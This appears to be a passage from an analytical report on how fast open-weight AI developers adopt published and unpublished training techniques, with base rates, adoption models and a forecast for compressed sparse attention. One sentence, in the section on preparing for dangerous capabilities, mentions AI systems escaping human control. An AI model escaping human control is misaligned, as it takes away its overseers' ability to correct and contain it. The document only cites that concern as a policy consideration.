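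The later adopters changed DeepSeek's constraints. Motif Technologies found that mHC still let very large values build up in Motif 3. The mixing was stable, but w could repeatedly multiply a layer's output by up to 2. The company gradually lowered this limit to 1 during training. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* calls its version "identity Hyper-Connections", which suggests that it leaves the old streams unmixed. In *关于你的deepseek mHC可能不需要"m"*, a comment on the model's Hugging Face page, gl12b notes that Tencent cites an article arguing that this simpler version works better than mHC.

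### Why refusals are hard to count

Outsiders rarely learn about a failed test. MiniMax's sliding-window trials became public in October 2025 partly because the company had accidentally left the code for them in M2's release, and users asked why the model didn't use it. Detailed results followed only in May 2026. Without the leftover code, M2's configuration file would have looked the same as one from a company that had never tried sliding windows.

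Developers also have more reason to report some failures than others. *GLM-5* presents the variants Zhipu rejected alongside DSA, where they help justify choosing DSA. Sun was answering people who asked why MiniMax had abandoned linear attention. A company that never used a technique doesn't have to explain abandoning it, and publishing a failed trial would mainly save its competitors some computation.

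This could distort the evidence on MLA in particular. The detailed tests come from Moonshot and Zhipu, which both went on to use it. GQA did better in Zhipu's tests until the company changed how it applied the Muon optimizer. Another developer could have seen the same gap, kept GQA and published nothing. Its models would then be recorded only as another family without MLA, even though an optimizer setting caused the gap.

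## How long does it take to reproduce a technique that was never published?

In the cases so far, developers could read how a technique worked before they used it. OpenAI published no such description of o1, its first reasoning model, yet DeepSeek released a model with similar abilities about four months later. Reproduction is harder to date when the original method is secret, because outsiders can see when a competitor's model reaches the same scores, but the competitor may have used a different method.

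### OpenAI's o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model to do this with reinforcement learning, and that scores rose with more training and with more time to reason. It did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored the answers. Users saw only summaries of the reasoning, so competitors could not train directly on the full text.

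Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) mention earlier clues in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, including OpenAI's paper on rewarding individual reasoning steps and its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. They write that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computation when they answer. DeepSeek had also published its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, seven months before o1-preview.

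Competitors still had to find out which rewards to use, whether the model should search through alternative solutions, and how to get useful reasoning out of very long answers. The paper on rewarding individual steps was one of the main public clues, but DeepSeek abandoned that approach while developing R1.

R1 came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and also puts R1 130 days behind the closed frontier at its release. The matching figures suggest R1 had caught up with o1-preview on that index. But on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12.1 points behind o1. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

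Both figures probably overstate how long it took to work out a method. DeepSeek and Alibaba had shown previews of reasoning models by the end of 2024. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 165 days after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, that gap is more than ten times as long as Anthropic took to reproduce the technique. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer than these dates suggest.

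It is still unclear whether R1's method is the same as o1's. Moonshot independently arrived at a similarly simple approach for Kimi k1.5, without tree search or rewards for individual steps. That makes it more plausible that OpenAI used something similar, but the approach may just be the easiest of several ways to get the result.

### The models that followed GPT-3

Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, is the most detailed study of an earlier case. It examines how other developers acquired models like GPT-3. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but described its design and training in a paper in May 2020, so competitors had much more to work from than they did with o1.

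Cottier wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and estimated when each was finished, how much its computation cost and how many people worked on it. Seven of them counted as "GPT-3-like", meaning that they didn't use a mixture of experts, took at least 10²³ operations to train and were about as capable as GPT-3 or better.

DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, only seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. But it did not publish Gopher until December 2021, a year after finishing it, so the lag between publications was about a year and a half. According to Rethink Priorities, OpenAI had also held back GPT-3 for about four months.

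The first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the original. Meta also gave researchers access to the weights. The research group EleutherAI had tried earlier and failed. Most other developers preferred to build something larger or different, as Google did with its 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so the 23 months are a poor measure of how soon a competitor could have built an equivalent.

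Cottier identifies the cost of computation as the main obstacle, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. The table gives the study's central estimates, some of which are very uncertain. For example, the estimated cost of GPT-3's final training run ranges from $5 million to $33 million.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
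| Computation including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the fall in cost came from better chips. Training data and algorithmic ideas were minor obstacles, because data cost far less than computation and most of the ideas became public.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but Cottier thinks they were held back because they didn't realise how useful it would be. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up its imitators more than anything else did. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

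Much of this is now out of date. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no model available for immediate download was clearly better than GPT-3. Today many are. Computation on GPT-3's scale is also no longer a serious barrier. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's small 2023 model, Qwen-7B, reached Cottier's threshold of about 10²³ training operations, and Kimi K2's pretraining took 30 times as many. Cottier also expected the leading developers to publish less about their methods, and OpenAI's silence about o1 fits that prediction. Missing knowledge may therefore be a bigger obstacle now than it was for GPT-3.

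### How far open models trail closed ones

Outsiders usually can't date the reproduction of a secret technique, so researchers measure how long open-weight models take to reach closed models' benchmark scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the benchmark data and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them.

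The average gap was four months under a rule that is lenient toward open models. Requiring open models to have the higher estimated score raises the gap to six months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, uses a method from educational testing. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task:

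probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800 on CAISI's capability scale, close to the score of GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points on the scale multiplies the odds of success on a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead makes its odds about 14 times as high as V4-Pro's. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

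CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found Zhipu's model about level with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. Cloutier and colleagues used different benchmarks and also found that GLM-5.2 had caught up with GPT-5.2.

Others have measured hacking ability alone. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Barry used an Epoch AI index for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The table puts these results next to the general ones.

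| Source | Published in 2026 | Ability | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | Best available each day | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | May | General | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | July | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

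Part of the variation comes from when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so gaps measured on release day are shorter than average.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. V4-Pro scored 96% on a set of public mathematics problems, one point more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4-Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not. Private tests can overstate the gap if evaluators run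 open models through outside services that serve them badly.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to match each new generation of closed models as they took to match the one before. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1 and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the analysts treat as the first of the current generation of agents. But GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it, well over half the time they took for o1. With only three generations to compare, the trend depends heavily on which model is treated as the start of each one.

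### Why a capability gap is not a technique lag

A developer can know exactly how a competitor's model works and still have a worse one because it has less computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Differences in training data have the same effect. Even if a competitor knew everything about a closed model on the day it came out, it might need three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. In all these cases, the capability gap is longer than the technique lag.

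Release dates can hide part of the leader's advantage. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it. That gave OpenAI a seven-month start by the time competitors could try the model. The measurements also leave out closed models that are never released.

Training on a closed model's answers can shorten the capability gap without any transfer of technique. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude on a large scale. Gwern's *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, a list of links, summarises the allegation as more than 16 million conversations through over 24,000 fake accounts. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges. At a guess of 10,000 tokens each, that comes to:

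10 million × 10,000 = 100 billion tokens

DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to train its smaller distilled models, which did well on reasoning tests, so the alleged amount could make a real difference. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by several times, but probably not by ten. Distillation doesn't remove the need for reinforcement learning, because a model that works with tools has to learn from its own mistakes.

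A student model may also learn little about a subject if it has seen few of the teacher's answers on it. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 76.2% for leading American models. The article's headline suggests that distillation may explain the gap. It could if Claude and similar models refused to write exploits for the public, though Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on such tasks.

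### Is it enough to know that something is possible?

Edwin Mansfield's 1985 survey of 100 American firms measured how quickly secrets leaked in other industries. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year. These figures cover only what rivals knew, while DeepSeek's 130 days also include building a model. Reasoning models therefore seem to have spread unusually fast, although comparing one well-known success with an average over 100 firms is weak evidence.

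One explanation is that the most valuable thing to learn about a method is that it works at all. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. A laboratory that expects one of ten risky projects to succeed has to divide its researchers and chips among them. Once a competitor demonstrates a result, the laboratory can move most of its researchers and chips to that project and keep going after early failures. DeepMind and Google's response to GPT-3 fits this explanation, since they had everything they needed to build such a model except a reason to do so.

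In biology, DeepMind showed in late 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 program could predict protein shapes very accurately, but at first described the design only in outline. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, without knowing AlphaFold 2's exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it.

But RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, averaging 80.3% on a standard measure compared with 90.2%. It used perhaps half as much computation, so missing details may not explain the whole difference. Still, the gap gives some support to the view that engineering knowledge is the harder part, as do the four months between R1 and the update that caught up with o1 on the tests of Cloutier and colleagues. Epoch AI also finds that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computation for experiments than for final training runs, even though they can read their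 competitors' papers. Zhipu had DeepSeek's equations for multi-head latent attention but still had to discover why it worked badly with the Muon optimizer.

The spread of R1's method gives a rough idea of how much time a published recipe saves. DeepSeek took 130 days to follow o1, whose recipe was unpublished, while Ai2 released a model trained with GRPO 23 days after DeepSeek published R1. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because Ai2 only updated a small model that it had already trained. The 130 days may also be short for an unpublished technique, because DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm and a strong base model, and OpenAI had announced which kind of training to try.

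OpenAI announced that o1 could reason because it had a product to sell. But a developer that finds a cheaper way to train or a better way to filter data can use it without mentioning it. Competitors then see only a somewhat better or cheaper model, with no particular result to aim for. They may take much longer to find such a technique than DeepSeek took to follow o1, and outsiders couldn't measure the delay because they wouldn't know when it began.

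## What can adoption lags tell a forecaster about lead times?

A developer that published a change to pretraining was usually the only one using it for four to nine months. Half of its competitors took about two years or longer to adopt it, or never did. A forecaster can use these lags to estimate how long a developer will be the only one using a technique, but they are less useful for estimating how long that developer will stay ahead in capability.

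### First adopter and typical adopter

When one developer has a technique, a forecaster may want to know when the first other developer will release a model that uses it, or when most other developers will have. Both forecasts need a fixed list of developers, a start date and a rule for what counts as using the technique.

Say there are ten other developers, and each has a 5% chance of adopting the technique in any month, whatever the others do. The chance that a particular developer is still without it after t months is 0.95ᵗ, which falls to one half at:

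t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 months

The originator is alone only while none of the ten competitors has adopted the technique. The chance of that falls to one half in about 1.4 months, a tenth of the time it takes for a single competitor. The sixth adopter, which makes a majority, typically arrives after 15.5 months. With twenty competitors instead of ten, the median wait for the first adopter drops to 0.7 months, even though each developer adopts at the same speed as before.

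These figures allow for adoption in the first few weeks, which is impossible if a developer has to pretrain a new model. Adding a fixed four-month delay gives 5.4 months for the first adopter and 19.5 months for a majority. Multi-token prediction (MTP) roughly followed this pattern, reaching its first outside developer after 4 months and half of the 17 families within 23 months.

The monthly chance of adoption can also change. The 17 families spent a combined 426 months without multi-head latent attention (MLA), and eight of them adopted it, a rate of 1.9% per month. The rate rose from 0.8% in the first 15 months to 3.2% afterwards. A forecaster who extrapolated the early rate in August 2025 would have expected about two more adopters by December 2026, but there were six.

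### What happens when developers decide together

Developers read the same reports and wait for the same software, so their decisions are not independent. Each developer's average chance of adopting in the first month is 5% throughout the table, but the decisions are linked in different ways.

| How the ten developers decide | Median months to the first adopter | Months until a first adopter is 90% likely |
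|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Independently, but the technique may be good (9% per month) or poor (1%), with equal chances | 1.9 | 16 |
| In three groups that each move together | 4.5 | 15 |
| All together | 13.5 | 45 |

Doubt about the technique itself hardly changes the median wait but makes a long wait much more likely. If nobody has adopted the technique after six months, the chance that it is the poor kind rises from 50% to more than 99%.

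### Choosing a reference class

A base rate is how often, or how quickly, something happened in similar past cases, which are called the reference class. The most useful features for sorting techniques into reference classes seem to be whether the originator published the recipe and whether others can try the technique at full size on a model they already have.

Two recent cases come from DeepSeek V4, released on 24 April 2026. According to Raschka's gallery, V4's heavily compressed attention (HCA) appeared in Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base on 5 November. V4's constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which DeepSeek had described around New Year, appeared in modified form in Motif 3 on 21 July.

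| Recipe | Full-size trial | Months to the first outside model |
|---|---|---|
| Published | On an existing model | GRPO 0.8 (after R1), multi-teacher distillation 1, NTK-aware scaling 2, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) 4.4, YaRN 8 |
| Published | Needs new pretraining | MLA 4, MTP 4, latent experts 4.5, HCA 6.4, mHC 6.7, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) 8.7, small experts at most 15 |
| Unpublished | On an existing model | o1-style reasoning 4.3 |
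| Unpublished | Needs new training | AlphaFold 2 about 7, with lower accuracy |

The median adoption lag is 2 months for published techniques that work on an existing model and 6.4 months for those that need new pretraining. The first figure is sensitive to GRPO's start date, and rises to 4.4 months if the lag is counted from GRPO's publication, seven months before Alibaba's first known use. The unpublished techniques have only one case each, too few for a base rate.

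Other industries are slower. Mansfield found that details of new products reached rivals within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, which tracks the spread of ideas through citations, puts the most common lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The most common lag is closer to that of a typical adopter than to that of the first, so these figures are best compared with the two years or more that half of the model families needed. The comparison is still rough, because citing a paper is a different event from releasing a product.

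### The parts of a lead time

A lead time has up to three parts: internal use before publication, the time from publication to adoption, and the time from adoption to comparable capability. Forecasters can measure only the second with any accuracy from the open record.

Internal use can last longer than the public lag. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, note that Q*, the project that became o1, existed by November 2023, ten months before OpenAI released o1-preview. R1 followed about four months after the release, and the update that caught up with o1 came four months after that:

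10 + 4 + 4 = 18 months

The public gap between the two releases was less than a quarter of those 18 months. But OpenAI may not have had a finished method in November 2023, so 18 months is closer to an upper limit on its lead.

Buck and Anders think competition now pushes companies to release models sooner. Anthropic, for example, published evaluation results for its Mythos model one month after it began using the model internally. Buck and Anders guess that working inside a leading company is worth about as much as seeing public information 2.5 months early. That figure covers information useful to AI safety, and they consider algorithms the least important part of that information, so it is a poor estimate of how long techniques stay secret.

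Open developers usually use a technique internally for a shorter time before publishing it, but there is still some delay. DeepSeek must have settled V3's design before a pretraining run of about 55 days, and it published the design only when the model came out.

The last part depends heavily on computing power. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and has to wait for better algorithms to make up the difference. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. The follower would then need:

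ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a much faster rate for capabilities someone has already reached. A sixtyfold annual fall would cut the wait to less than seven months. A commenter on the post objects that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, which would make the fall look steeper than it is. A forecaster who knows the adoption lag to within a few months may therefore still be uncertain by more than a year about when the follower will catch up.

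Buck and Anders point out that open models probably learned a good deal by training on answers from a leader's models, so the open developers' algorithms may be further behind than their own models' scores suggest.

### Objections to using past lags

The reference classes are too optimistic because people remember the techniques that spread. The seven techniques that needed pretraining have a median lag of 6.4 months. Adding three that nobody else had adopted after two years would raise the median to 7.7 months, and adding eight would leave no median, because most of the techniques would have no adopter. A forecaster can avoid this bias by listing techniques when they are published and following all of them, including those that fail to spread. Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations can't help with this because it starts from what Meta and DeepSeek put into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It does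 show how long an idea can wait to be used, since one of the 36, a way of dividing work on a graphics chip, dates from 2014.

Open developers also differ from secretive ones in compute and aims. A company training a flagship model on ten times as many chips has more to lose from a failed experiment, but it can also run larger trials. How much these differences matter depends on how much compute a new technique takes to develop.

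Barnett added up the computation used for experiments in the original papers and found that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with the computation used to train GPT-2, or with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. But among innovations that needed significant computation, the total grew about 2.5-fold each year. MLA's published experiments took 1.56 × 10²³ operations, about 3,900 times as many as those for the original transformer. Barnett's totals leave out unpublished failures and much of the later testing in large models.

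Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that developers couldn't simply scale them up from small versions. This is compatible with Barnett's result, which gives every innovation equal weight. Lags from the open record are therefore more useful for forecasting modest efficiency improvements than breakthroughs whose value is only clear at large scale.

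A capability usually requires more than one technique. If a follower needs three techniques and has an independent 60% chance of adopting each within a year, its chance of adopting all three in that time is 0.6³, or 22%. Developers sometimes copy a whole design at once, as Moonshot did with DeepSeek-V3, and then the chance is much closer to 60%. Neither figure includes the data and training environments a capability may also need.

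Independent invention is easy to mistake for copying. In the autumn of 2026, three developers released models that pass each token through some of their layers more than once, which adds computation without adding weights. Raschka's gallery lists NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter version on 16 October (20 blocks repeated twice), Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November (12 layers, three times) and Zhipu's GLM-5.4 on 23 November (28 layers, twice). Another small model had already repeated its whole stack in July, and five weeks is hardly enough to read about the idea, test it and train a model as large as GLM-5.4, so the three developers probably worked in parallel or from older research.

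This matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to keep a technique secret, because secrecy does not stop a competitor who is already working on the same idea. It has little effect on a forecast of when competitors will have the technique.

Finally, lags may shorten as AI writes more of the kernels and training code. First-adopter lags haven't shortened yet. They were 4 months for MLA and MTP, published in 2024, and between 4.5 and 6.7 months for the three techniques from 2026. This is only weak evidence against a speedup, since developers settled the designs of many 2026 models before the latest coding agents existed. Faster programming also doesn't shorten the training run itself. If pretraining takes 3.5 months of a 6.4-month lag, doubling the speed of everything else only reduces the lag to about 5 months.

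Automating research could lengthen leads. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to run more of the best models on their own research. Buck and Anders add that a company confident of its lead would feel less pressure to release anything, so its internal use of models could grow while the public lag shrinks.

### Export controls

Barnett argues that US controls on AI chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because these countries probably already have enough hardware for the necessary experiments. The record of open models fits this argument, since Chinese companies developed MLA, DSA and KDA under export controls, and most of the companies that adopted them are also Chinese.

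The argument for export controls is that a developer who knows a technique still needs the chips to use it at full scale. Epoch AI doubts that copied innovations can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, and notes that leading companies also read open developers' papers and copy from them. It thinks the US-China gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, partly because of the controls.

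The two positions concern different parts of a lead. Controls have little effect on when a competitor first uses a technique, but they can delay when it matches the leader's capability. Helen Toner told Robert Wiblin that people have never agreed on what the controls are for, which may be why both sides can find support in the same record.

### Secrecy about algorithms

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines how a company could protect a technique. The case for protection is that a stolen technique can improve every later model, whereas stolen weights give the thief only one model. The most valuable ideas may also be short enough to leak in a conversation.

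Protecting a technique at the two highest of RAND's five security levels might require a company to divide researchers among isolated facilities and restrict their travel and communication. RAND takes no position on which techniques deserve this, but one factor it lists is "shelf life", which includes the time until someone else finds the same idea. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that if innovations are easy to replicate, other companies will catch up shortly after a breakthrough.

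o1 suggests that secrecy may add little once the result is public. DeepSeek needed about four months without OpenAI's recipe, no longer than developers have needed to use many published architectures. An improvement that competitors can't see, such as better data filtering, might stay exclusive for much longer.

### Time to prepare for dangerous capabilities

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous capability and widely available models with it an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can use this time to secure infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment or improve disease monitoring. A 2025 Lawfare article made a similar argument about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached a worrying level of skill related to bioweapons, and the article treated this as a leading indicator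 of when widely available models would reach that level.

Supporters of nonproliferation want to prevent the spread instead. Toner discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, lock down model weights and build in safeguards against misuse. They argue that society cannot rely on adapting, because enough people would attempt an attack and a single success could be catastrophic.

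Toner accepts much of the danger but thinks indefinite restriction would fail. The first model with a given capability may need an enormous computing cluster, but a few years later a good gaming computer may be enough, so enforcement would become ever more invasive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* adds that even nuclear nonproliferation, which had enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck, came at an enormous cost. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues that controlling the spread of capabilities becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses too.

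Toner favours delaying open releases to lengthen the buffer, but warns that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very quickly. Toner also doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

The first-adopter calculation supports the concern about numbers. A buffer ends when the first developer releases the capability openly, however long the typical developer takes. Defenders who planned around the typical lag of 13.5 months in the earlier example would be a year late. A technique's adoption lag is also only part of the buffer, because a model can use the technique and still lack the dangerous capability.

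### A worked forecast for compressed sparse attention

DeepSeek V4 also introduced compressed sparse attention (CSA), which reads selected parts of a compressed cache. Together with HCA, it reduces the growing part of V4-Pro's cache to 9.62 KiB per token, about a tenth of the 93 KiB in GLM-5.2. On 26 November 2026, seven months after V4's release, Raschka's gallery listed no other developer's model with CSA. When will the first one appear? To count, a model must have its own open weights, not V4's, and its configuration file or report must identify the attention as CSA or DeepSeek's later version, CSA2.

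Other developers may want CSA or neglect it. For wanted techniques that need pretraining, the model uses a four-month delay, then a 30% chance each month that someone adopts the technique. This is roughly the rate at which the first outside models appeared for the seven published pretraining techniques and DSA. For neglected techniques, the model uses a 2% monthly chance. Hyper-connections took 19 months to reach DeepSeek V4, and no known large open model yet uses mixture-of-depths, published in 2024, in its original form.

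DeepSeek's record would justify starting with about an 80% chance that others want CSA. MLA, small experts, MTP, DSA, HCA and mHC all reached other developers, though less noticed designs may not have. Baidu's choice is evidence against CSA, because ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base combines HCA with the older DSA instead. A starting chance of 65% seems more reasonable. Three months have passed since the four-month delay without an adopter, which lowers it again:

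0.65 × 0.7³ = 0.223 and 0.35 × 0.98³ = 0.329

0.223 / (0.223 + 0.329) ≈ 40%

The chance of a first adopter within the next six months is then:

0.40 × (1 − 0.7⁶) + 0.60 × (1 − 0.98⁶) ≈ 42%

The table shows how much the starting assumption matters.

| First outside model by | Starting at 50% | Starting at 65% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February 2027 | 22% | 30% | 41% |
| Late May 2027 | 32% | 42% | 57% |
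| Late November 2027 | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Under the middle assumption, the median date for an adopter to appear is late September 2027, with a 25% chance of one by early February 2027 and a 25% chance of none before mid-2030. CSA is unlikely to reach a majority of the 17 families before 2029, because fewer than half had MLA after 31 months and Tan and colleagues find that attention designs are becoming more varied.

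If someone successfully retrofitted CSA to an already trained model, that would justify a much earlier date, because developers would no longer have to wait for their next pretraining run. A later date would make sense if a careful test showed that DSA with shared token selections did just as well, or if DeepSeek dropped CSA from its next flagship. If the counting rule included related designs, such as the block-based sparse attention in Alibaba's experimental Qwen model of August 2026, the first adopter would already have appeared after four months.
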